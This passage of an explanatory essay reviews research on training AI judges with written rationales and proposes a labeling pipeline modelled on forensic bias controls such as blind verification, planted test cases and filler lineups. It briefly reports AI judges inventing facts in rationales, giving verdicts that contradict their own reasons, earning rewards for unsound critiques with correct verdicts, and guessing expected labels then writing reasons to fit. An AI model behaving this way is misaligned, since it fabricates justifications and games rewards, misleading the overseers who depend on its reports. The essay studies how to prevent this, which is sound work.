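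Kang and colleagues also applied a version of the first test for evidence-tracking, in which a decisive fact changes. Legal collaborators edited one such fact in each of 500 cases, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of a drug. The researchers then counted how often the model's cited law, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires.

| Teacher's instructions | Sentence score after imitation | Sentence score after both stages | Predictions that moved correctly |
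|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-first, unconstrained | 0.404 | 0.522 | 60% |
| Four steps, facts first | 0.422 | 0.551 | 83% |

The sentence score is 1 for an exact prediction and falls as the relative error grows. A score of 0.551 corresponds to a constant error of about 20%, and 0.522 to about 22%. That difference is slightly larger than the range Kang and colleagues found across five teachers, from a 7-billion-parameter model to Claude Opus 4.8.

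The 23-point difference on edited cases is much too large to come from the choice of 500 cases. Kang and colleagues report the same 83% in a separate comparison of training stages. There, the model trained on four-step rationales scored 43% before any training, 61% after imitation and 83% after reinforcement learning, so more than half of its improvement came from reinforcement learning. The model that started from answer-first rationales scored only 60% after both stages. Without its score after imitation alone, it is hard to say whether those rationales hurt its performance during imitation or left reinforcement learning with less to build on.

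This is the best evidence so far that how an author argues for a known verdict affects what a model learns. It shows that rationales written after the verdict can differ greatly in value, and that an author who has to set out the facts first may write much better ones. Both teachers saw the judgment, so this is not evidence for writing rationales blind to the verdict. A third teacher that never saw the judgment would have shown how much of the problem remains after the four steps.

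Kang and colleagues go too far when they take the 83% as evidence that the model's reasoning drives its predictions. The test measured the model's predictions, not what it wrote about the edited fact. A model could correctly predict a harsher sentence when an injury becomes more serious and still give reasons unrelated to the change.

One of their examples shows how a well-ordered rationale can go wrong. A man pushes his neighbor in a dispute over drainage pipes and breaks the neighbor's leg. The rationale lists the facts, cites the right article of the criminal code and starts from a sentence of about a year. It then reduces this to 10 months because the defendant "voluntarily surrendered" and confessed. The court sentenced him to 12 months. Neither the surrender nor the confession appears in the printed case description or in the facts the rationale extracted in its first step. The description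 may be an abridged version of what the model read, but if it is complete, the model invented both mitigating facts while following all four steps.

### Training a model to follow bad reasons

A model's reasons are of little use to a reader if it reaches its verdict some other way. *SCOTT*, a 2023 method by Peifeng Wang and colleagues for training small models on a larger model's reasoning, addressed this problem by deliberately using rationales for wrong answers.

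In this method, the teacher sees the correct answer and writes a rationale, favoring words that are much more likely when it sees that answer than when it sees a wrong answer or none. This is meant to stop the teacher from writing vague text that would suit any answer. The teacher also writes rationales for wrong answers. The student receives a question with one of these rationales and learns to give the wrong answer that the rationale supports. A marker in the input labels these exercises as counterfactual.

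In the soldiers example, the student might read that 2,000 minus 1,050 is 1,400, and it would then have to answer 700 meters a day. SCOTT thus teaches the student to let its answer depend on the reasoning, even when the reasoning is bad. Con-J's training also used rationales for wrong verdicts, but as text for the model to avoid.

Wang and colleagues found that this gave about the same accuracy as ordinary training on rationales, and that the student's answers followed its reasoning more closely. That would be valuable in an overseer, because someone who found a mistake in the rationale would then have a good reason to distrust the verdict. But this training makes rationales more faithful without making them track the evidence any better, so a student that always follows its reasoning will still reach the wrong verdict when it invents a bug.

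SCOTT also conflicts with the advice from Peng and colleagues. Its teacher chooses words because they depend on the answer, which should raise trajectory anchoring. The two goals are compatible in principle, since "the subtraction should give 950" depends on which answer is right and a reader can also check it. But a measure of dependence alone can't distinguish that sentence from empty praise for answer 2.

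### Checking the content of the reasons

The difficulty with such measures suggests a third position, that developers should worry less about when an author learned the verdict and more about whether the reasons are true, important and sufficient. If a program can confirm that answer 1 subtracts incorrectly, it hardly matters whether the author already knew the verdict when writing that down.

The reward that counts matching human reasons, which raised the share of human points a judge recovered from about 25% to 37%, is one attempt to do this. Wang, Liu and colleagues have the judge list its reasons in order of importance and then give a verdict. Another model matches the list to the points that human experts made, using each reason at most once. The reward is

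$$\text{reward} = \mathbb{1}[\hat V = V] \times \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k} P_k\, m_k$$

where $n$ is the number of human points, $m_k$ is 1 if the judge's $k$-th reason matches one of them and 0 otherwise, and $P_k$ is the share of the first $k$ reasons that match. A wrong verdict earns nothing. If the experts made four points and the judge's first three reasons match three of them, a correct verdict earns 0.75.

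When Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the reasons by the reward for the verdict, the judge's reasons and verdict disagreed in 0.9% of cases, compared with 16.5% when they added the rewards. When they rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons.

Judges trained this way did better than judges trained on verdicts alone, especially on JudgeBench, a test of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions. A 14-billion-parameter judge scored 79.1% instead of 70.0%, and a 30-billion-parameter judge scored 82.0% instead of 75.7%. The larger judge was also more useful for training another model, whose creative writing score rose from 62.0% to 69.1%. The gain on hard prompts was about two points, within the margin of error.

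These are substantial improvements, but the judge may partly be learning what a particular group of annotators tends to mention. On creative writing examples from different annotators, the share of human points the judge recovered rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Verdict-only training lowered that share to 16.8%, so the reward at least prevented a decline.

#### Whether the human standard came after the verdict

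The human points come from HelpSteer3, whose annotators probably chose their scores before explaining them, so the standard may itself include reasons written to justify those scores.

An example in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* suggests this is a real problem. A user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. The first response begins "Geoffrey Howe, not Geoffrey Hurd" and explains that Howe may have used a metaphor. An annotator starts by declaring the second response better, then faults the first for not pointing out the wrong name, even though it did. Another comment correctly credits a response with naming Howe, but the model that turned the feedback into a checklist discarded that comment because it conflicted with the mistaken complaint.

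All three points in the finished checklist are against the first response. One is fair, since the response gives no source for Howe's supposed remark. Another, that the response doesn't address the hypnosis claim, is debatable, because the response does say that the remark was not a claim of hypnosis. The instructions for making checklists also keep only criticisms, so they would tend to leave out the losing response's strengths even without a conflict. A single example can't show how often this happens, and careless reading might explain the mistake as well as rationalization does.

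Any gaps in the checklist affect the reward. Suppose the judge earning 0.75 also spots a genuine error that every annotator missed and puts it first. Its three matching reasons move down one place, and the reward falls to $\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{3} + \frac{3}{4}\right) = 0.48$. This is a serious drawback for an overseer that may eventually need to notice what people overlook.

#### Decision certificates

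Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) use no human reasons in *Judging the Justification*. They treat each rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should be enough to justify its verdict, and score it on three qualities.

- **Soundness:** A checking model breaks the rationale into claims and tests whether the cited evidence supports each one and whether each conclusion follows from the claims before it. A conclusion is only as sound as the weakest claim it rests on.
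- **Coverage:** Another model reads the question and both responses and lists up to six issues that matter to the comparison. The score is the share of these issues, weighted by importance, that the rationale addresses with sound claims.
- **Decision support:** The scoring program works out whether the verified claims would still justify the verdict if everything the rationale left open went against it.

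A rationale's overall score is the geometric mean of the three, so high scores on two can't make up for a very low score on the third.

The soldiers problem shows how decision support works. In mathematics, correctness has a weight of 0.40, and following instructions, completeness and clarity share the other 0.60. A rationale that proves only that answer 2 is correct and answer 1 is wrong gets $0.40 - 0.60 = -0.20$ in the worst case, which becomes 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it also establishes that the answers are equal in the other respects, the worst case rises to 0.40, which becomes 0.70 on that scale. The score therefore penalizes omissions, as intended. But most people would think the wrong total is enough to decide between the answers, so fixed weights may reward judges for discussing clarity after they have found the decisive error.

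For each training item, Sun and colleagues collected eight judgments from two models that were not shown the correct verdict. They ranked correct verdicts above incorrect ones, and ordered judgments with the same verdict by rationale score. They could therefore use items where all eight judgments were right, because these could still teach the judge to prefer a good justification over a poor one. They discarded items where all eight were wrong, which again removed the hardest cases.

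The method produced more accurate judges than training on verdict correctness alone. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle differences between responses, a Llama judge scored 67.0% rather than 63.3%, and a Qwen judge 76.2% rather than 73.5%. On JudgeBench, where a judge had to be right with the responses in both orders, both gained between three and four points. The Llama judge's reasons were also closer to human reasons, although Sun and colleagues hadn't trained it on any human reasons.

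Unlike Kang and colleagues' test, Sun and colleagues' test with edited evidence examined the rationales themselves. They made small edits to one response in each of 1,000 pairs that changed an important issue, then checked what the judge wrote about that issue. In its rationales, the Llama judge updated its assessment in 88.9% of cases, up from 64.5%, and repeated a claim that was no longer true in 11.1%, down from 34.0%. For the Qwen judge, updates rose from 87.2% to 93.4% and outdated claims fell from 30.5% to 7.3%. This is the strongest evidence that training can make a judge's reasons follow the facts. Sun and colleagues caution that it doesn't show the reasons reflect how the judge reached its decision, and that the scores depend on the models doing the checking.

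These results support checking the content of rationales, but they don't show that the order of verdict and rationale is unimportant. In both studies, the judge wrote its rationales without seeing the correct verdict, so neither tested whether content checks can fix verdict-first rationales. A direct comparison would need blind and verdict-first rationales for the same items, each with and without the checks.

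The verdict can also bias the checks themselves. In Sun and colleagues' method, the model that lists the important issues is given neither the rationale nor the verdict, much as a fingerprint examiner is supposed to study the trace before the suspect's print. If it were given the verdict, it could fill the list with the losing response's faults, and a one-sided rationale would then receive full marks for coverage.

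## A labeling pipeline that controls who knows what, and when

The pipeline below is a proposal for controlling what the author of a rationale knows while writing it. Laboratories and AI researchers have tried most of its parts, but nobody has tested them together. The labelers can be people or models.

| Step | Who does it | Do they know the label? | Forensic counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the item | Coordinator | Yes | Case manager |
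| Record the evidence, then give a provisional verdict | First labeler | No | Sequential unmasking |
| Explain or revise | First labeler | Yes | Limits on changing the first reading |
| Examine a sample again | Second labeler | No | Blind re-examination |
| Supply false verdicts on a sample | Coordinator | Yes | Planted test cases |

### Keeping the label from the labeler

The coordinator, which can be a program with a person in charge of it, keeps the labels. It sends the labeler the soldiers problem and the two answers in random order, without field names such as "chosen" and "rejected". If the task calls for a worked solution, the coordinator withholds it until the labeler has finished a first reading.

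Showing labelers everything and asking them to be careful would be cheaper, but it seems unlikely to prevent bias. Models that researchers told to hide a known answer still depended on it, and instructions don't seem to help people much either. In *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, a study of police professionals, brief prompts to focus on the evidence and look for ways to disprove a theory did not directly reduce bias, although participants proposed more objective next steps.

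At the Houston Forensic Science Center, case managers act as intermediaries between the people who request tests and the analysts who run them. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* credits this arrangement with making the laboratory more efficient and removing sources of bias. In *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science*, Thompson (2019) reports similar gains in efficiency, based on interviews with 56 laboratory managers at 11 agencies around the world. In some disciplines, work had sped up because examiners spent less time on irrelevant case details. Some managers dismissed as impractical what other laboratories were already doing.

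These are managers' impressions, and managers who had adopted the procedures had reason to speak well of them. In a survey answered by 174 of 488 US laboratory directors, most recognized contextual bias as a potential problem, but only a minority of laboratories had begun to manage context.

### A record that the labeler can't quietly rewrite

The labeler first lists findings, each with an exact quotation and a level of confidence. For the soldiers problem, the labeler might quote the line where answer 1 subtracts 1,050 from 2,000 and gets 1,400, give the correct result of 950, and mark the finding as certain. The labeler might also note that answer 2 skips a step, and mark this as doubtful. "No error found" has to be an acceptable entry, because labelers who are required to report an error will usually report one, even if the answer has none.

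The coordinator then saves a copy that the labeler can't edit, and only afterwards asks for a provisional verdict, which may be "undecided". A program can check that each quoted passage exists, but not whether the criticism of it is fair. So far, the only good evidence that locked notes help AI judges comes from cases where the summaries were equally good.

Next, the coordinator reveals the label for every item where the provisional verdict was wrong or undecided, and for a random sample of items where it was right. The labeler may add findings, but must support each one with a quotation and explain why they missed it on the first reading. They may withdraw a finding marked as certain only if a second labeler agrees. All changes go into a separate entry, so the first reading stays visible. The labeler may also refuse to support the label.

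The dataset should store with each rationale what its author knew and when they learned it. Quigley-McBride and colleagues' worksheet for examiners is a model for this. Besides the three ratings, it has space for the source of each piece of information and for ways to limit any harm that information might do. An automatic log could do the same for a dataset. If verdict-first rationales turned out to damage a judge, the developer could then find and remove them.

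Laboratories are only beginning to use unmasking procedures of this kind, and they have published little about the effect on errors. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Costa Rica* (2025) describes a pilot in that country's questioned-documents section that combined training, sequential unmasking and blind tests. The department presents the results as a foundation for full-scale use but gives no figures. New Zealand's government laboratory tried out a protocol for managing context in bloodstain analysis. Thompson reports that the laboratory considered the trial a success and was looking to extend the protocol to other disciplines. *A Forensic Science-Based Model for Identifying and Mitigating Forensic Mental Health Expert Biases* (DiCiro and Sreenivasan, 2025) proposes the expanded unmasking procedure for psychiatric and psychological evaluations. But *Decision-making at the crime scene*, a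 review of the research, finds it unclear how investigators could apply the procedure at a crime scene, where context is hard to withhold. Withholding context is much easier when people are judging text on a screen.

### A second reading by someone who doesn't know the first

In blind re-examination, a second examiner repeats the key judgments without the information that might have biased the first. The best evidence for this method is a field study of firearms casework, *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison*. The odds that two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence were about five times higher when the second didn't know the first one's conclusion. For example, if informed reviewers disagreed in 5% of cases, blind reviewers would disagree in about 21%.

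According to *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, the gap was wider when the first examiner had higher professional status, which suggests that the second examiner deferred to the first. The same review calls informed verification worse than ineffective, because it makes one opinion look like two. Scientific American describes a Rhode Island case in which examiners wrongly matched two cartridge cases fired from different guns, and informed verification compounded the mistake. However, more disagreement between examiners does not necessarily mean that more errors are caught.

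An experiment that Thompson describes also provides some evidence to the contrary. In it, 46 bloodstain examiners each judged 12 patterns. Investigative information and other scientific findings influenced their interpretations, but a colleague's reported opinion did not.

Houston's firearms section completed 40 blind verifications by the end of 2018, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). In eight of them, the two examiners reached different conclusions, then consulted and agreed without a third examiner. A labeling team should keep both original conclusions in such cases, because the agreed one may just be the senior person's.

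*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* estimates that a blind second examiner would contradict 81% of wrongly excluded matches and repeat the error in the other 19%. Part of the benefit comes from changing the examiner, because a few people make a disproportionate share of these errors and a randomly chosen colleague is likely to make fewer. This is a reason to use a different model rather than another copy of the first as the second labeler.

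The second labeler should check every rationale that changed after the reveal, plus perhaps 5% of the others. They would first read the item themselves, then judge individual claims from the first labeler's rationale without knowing the label or who wrote the claims.

#### Adding claims that are known to be false

The coordinator can test the second labeler by mixing false claims, such as "answer 1 divides by three days instead of two", with the real findings. This borrows from the evidence lineup, where prints that don't belong to the suspect are called "fillers". If the second labeler accepts the false claims as readily as the real findings, their approval is little evidence that a finding is correct.

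In *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?*, Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) tested lineups of four prints on 347 undergraduates and then on 105 forensic science students. The table shows how often participants matched the trace to the suspect's print.

| Participants and procedure | Suspect left the trace | Suspect did not |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates, suspect's print only | 67.7% | 35.7% |
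| Undergraduates, lineup | 38.5% | 13.2% |
| Forensic students, suspect's print only | 66.5% | 29.9% |
| Forensic students, lineup | 44.9% | 9.7% |

With a lineup, the likelihood ratio of a match to the suspect rose from 1.9 to 2.9 among undergraduates and from 2.2 to 4.6 among forensic students. But the lineup didn't make people better at comparing fingerprints. When no print matched, undergraduates with a lineup picked one 73% of the time, twice as often as those who saw only the suspect's print. Most of these wrong picks were fillers. Participants with a lineup were also more overconfident in their matches, even though they received feedback whenever they picked a filler.

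Experts are more cautious. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners rarely made errors. With lineups, however, they made fewer correct identifications and more often called the result inconclusive. Fillers therefore seem better for measuring a checker's reliability than for improving the checker's judgment.

### What a filter keeps from 10,000 items

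Most items shouldn't need a reveal at all, because a blind labeler will solve them. Suppose that a model tries each of 10,000 items four times, and that a try succeeds if the rationale names the real flaw. The chance of success is 0.95 per try on 60% of the items, 0.5 on 25% and 0.05 on 15%. An item with chance $p$ per try survives with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^4$$

A filter that checks only the verdict also lets lucky guesses through. The last two columns assume that a model that misses the flaw picks either of the two answers with equal probability, and that the coordinator keeps the first rationale whose verdict matches the label.

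| Items | Number | Kept if the rationale must name the flaw | Kept if only the verdict must match | Lucky guesses among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 154 |
| Medium | 2,500 | 2,344 | 2,490 | 830 |
| Hard | 1,500 | 278 | 1,424 | 1,288 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8,622 | 9,914 | 2,272 |

With the strict filter, about 8,620 items remain, but hard items fall from 15% of the data to about 3%. If the developer kept every successful rationale instead of one per item, only about 1% of the rationales would come from hard items. Even with 16 tries per item, only 840 hard items would pass, and a hard item would need 45 tries to have a 90% chance of passing.

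The verdict-only filter keeps 95% of the hard items, but nine out of ten of the hard rationales it keeps fail to name the real flaw, so it only appears to solve this problem. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about reinforcement learning for judges. With only two possible verdicts, training often rewards an unreliable critique because its verdict is correct.

The strict filter needs a record of the real flaw, which exists if the flaw was planted. For natural errors, the second labeler has to check the rationale's claims.

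### Inferred thinking traces

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used blind-and-filter on a large scale to reconstruct the reasoning behind human ratings of stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot replies. A reasoning model rated each item 16 times without seeing the human rating, and they kept the first attempt that gave the same rating. Where they had individual annotators' scores, they had already discarded items on which the annotators disagreed strongly, so some of the hardest cases never reached the filter.

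They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the reasoning and the ratings. Averaged over eight tasks, agreement between its rankings and people's rose from 0.197 to 0.281, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On one task, judging how engaging a story was, agreement fell from 0.275 to 0.048. Training on the ratings alone gave an average of 0.191. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the reasoning data, because the starting model was built to reason before answering and ratings-only training taught it to stop.

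A random guess is less likely to match the human rating on a five-point scale than in a choice between two answers, but it still matches one time in five. Over 16 tries, a random guesser would match the rating at least once on 97% of items. The improvement in agreement suggests that much of the reasoning was useful, but a match is weak evidence that any particular piece of reasoning resembles what the annotator thought. Zhang and colleagues accept that a match doesn't guarantee this, and suggest having annotators pick the version closest to their own reasoning.

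They also tested verdict-first explanations, written by an author who knew the human rating, though not for training. They had used the blind reasoning to write clearer rating guidelines for commercial models, and on three tasks they compared these with guidelines based on the verdict-first explanations. Average agreement was 0.274 with the original guidelines, 0.293 with the verdict-first ones and 0.313 with the blind ones. The verdict-first guidelines thus gave about half the improvement, even after an extra round of filtering. On chatbot replies, they led to slightly better rankings than the blind ones but larger errors in the ratings themselves. Three tasks are too few to settle much, but this is one of the few direct comparisons of the two kinds of rationale.

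### What to do with the items nobody solved

In the 10,000-item example, 1,378 items fail all four tries under the strict filter, and 1,222 of those are hard. Wrong labels will also end up in this group, because a blind labeler can't find a real flaw where there is none. If 2% of all labels were wrong, the group would grow to about 1,550 items, and 200 of them, or 13%, would have a wrong label. So revealing the label and asking for a defense of it is riskier for this group than for items picked at random from the dataset.

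The coordinator can start with a smaller hint. When the model gets an item wrong on every attempt, Li and colleagues choose one attempt at random and show the model a list of points a good critique should cover, noting which ones that attempt missed or got wrong. They withhold the correct preference and use the revised critique only if it reaches that preference. The full method beat its competitors on seven benchmarks, though separate rewards for better critiques also contributed to that result.

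This is a clever way to point an author toward the evidence without stating the verdict, but it can still reveal the verdict indirectly. Only failed attempts go back for revision, so a model could infer from the request that it should switch sides. A coordinator could prevent this by also returning some correct attempts. The list could also reveal the verdict if every point on it criticizes the same response.

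If the item is still unsolved, the coordinator reveals the label and marks whatever the labeler writes as verdict-first. A second labeler, working blind but with access to the original answers, then decides whether each claim is true and whether it matters. Zhang and colleagues used a weaker check on their verdict-first explanations. They removed any mention of the rating and had another model verify that the remaining text still led to that rating, but a fluent false argument could pass this test.

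If the claims fail, the developer can discard the reasons and keep the label, for example as a reward in reinforcement learning. Results for labels alone are mixed. Con-J was about as accurate when trained on verdicts without rationales, but ratings alone did not improve Zhang and colleagues' model. Even so, a label without a rationale seems better than one with an invented rationale. If the labeler objects to the label itself, a person should look at the item before anyone trains on it.

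### Supplying false verdicts on purpose

An objection is informative only if the labeler objects more often to wrong labels than to right ones. The coordinator measures this with items whose answers are certain, such as arithmetic problems or programs with planted bugs. It sends each item to the labeler in two separate conversations, one with the right label and one with the wrong label, and counts the objections in each condition. With 400 items, an objection rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

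Suppose a labeler objects to 60% of the wrong labels and 4% of the correct ones. Among the 1,550 unsolved items, 200 of which have wrong labels, it would raise 174 objections, and 120 of them would be justified. Of the 1,376 labels it accepted, 80 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 13% to about 6%.

These figures assume that the labeler handles real mislabeled items as well as it handles planted ones. It may not, because models reject a wrong answer more readily when they know the right one. The audit should include difficult items and report their results separately. The coordinator must keep the false-label rationales out of the training data, although any invented findings in them would make realistic fillers for testing the second labeler.

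Houston's experience shows that tests are hard to hide. Hundl and colleagues report that the laboratory planted 973 test cases in its normal workflow from September 2015 to the end of 2018. Analysts completed 901 of them and recognized 51 as tests. In the drug section, they recognized 31 of 284, or 11%. Analysts noticed handwriting too neat for a police officer, consecutive case numbers, and fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody would normally hold it. One examiner saw the quality division's name in the custody record. Another correctly identified a gun as a test, saying it "smelled familiar," although she had never handled it.

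People may behave differently when they know they are being tested, and *Blind testing in firearms* warns that declared tests may inflate accuracy. False labels should therefore arrive in the same format as real ones. Human labelers should know that the program exists, but not which items belong to it. Houston gave analysts a gift card for spotting a planted case and charged them a dollar for mistaking a real case for a planted one. It used their reasons for suspecting a case to make later tests more realistic.

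The laboratory counted all 901 completed cases as satisfactory, but when an item yielded no fingerprints, the analyst only had to use the correct procedure. Some of the planted cases were faulty. In one, staff had contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. A coordinator should likewise check an audit item before blaming the labeler for an unexpected answer.

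### Costs, leaks and wrong answers

Cost is a reasonable objection. Houston paid about $16,000 for its first 400 blood tubes and nearly $29,000 for toxicology supplies in 2018, though materials for the other sections cost little. Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a program needs at least two full-time staff. *A risk-based approach to cognitive bias in forensic science*, from South Australia's forensic laboratory, argues that each discipline's measures should match its risk, because some measures affect efficiency more than others and some have limited benefit.

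The blind tries take little compute. If the coordinator stops at the first success on each item, the model makes about 16,600 tries for the 10,000 items instead of 40,000, compared with 10,000 for one hinted rationale each. The checks could be a larger expense. Checking all 1,378 unsolved items and 5% of the others means about 1,800 checks, or 90 hours of human work at three minutes each, the time graduate students took to grade mathematics rationales. A developer with less money could have a second model do most of the checking and use people only where the models disagree.

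Labels can also leak through metadata, as they did in Houston. File names, timestamps or the order of the answers might reveal which answer won. A simple test is to give a separate model everything except the question and the answers and have it guess the label. With 1,000 items and two options, guessing should score between about 47% and 53%, and a higher score means something is leaking. This test won't detect a labeler that remembers the dataset from training. Only newly written items would rule that out.

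A blind labeler will sometimes be wrong. Hiding the label doesn't help an author who can't do the subtraction, and withholding reference material can make errors worse, as it apparently did for document examiners who saw the questioned signature first. The pipeline therefore lets the labeler see a worked solution after the first reading and the label at the end. It also keeps failed blind attempts, which a developer can use as examples of what the judge should avoid.

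The most difficult objection is that a model can guess the expected verdict without seeing it. If annotators usually preferred longer answers, a blind labeler can favor the longer one and write reasons to fit. The filter will keep that rationale if the guess is right. This was fine for Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to predict human ratings, but it is a failure in an overseer that should notice what annotators miss.

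The coordinator can discourage guessing by including some pairs in which both answers are equally good and others in which an edit has made the longer or tidier answer wrong. A labeler that reports a decisive flaw in one of two equally good answers has probably invented it. The coordinator must include enough equally good pairs that the labeler can't safely assume one answer is always worse.
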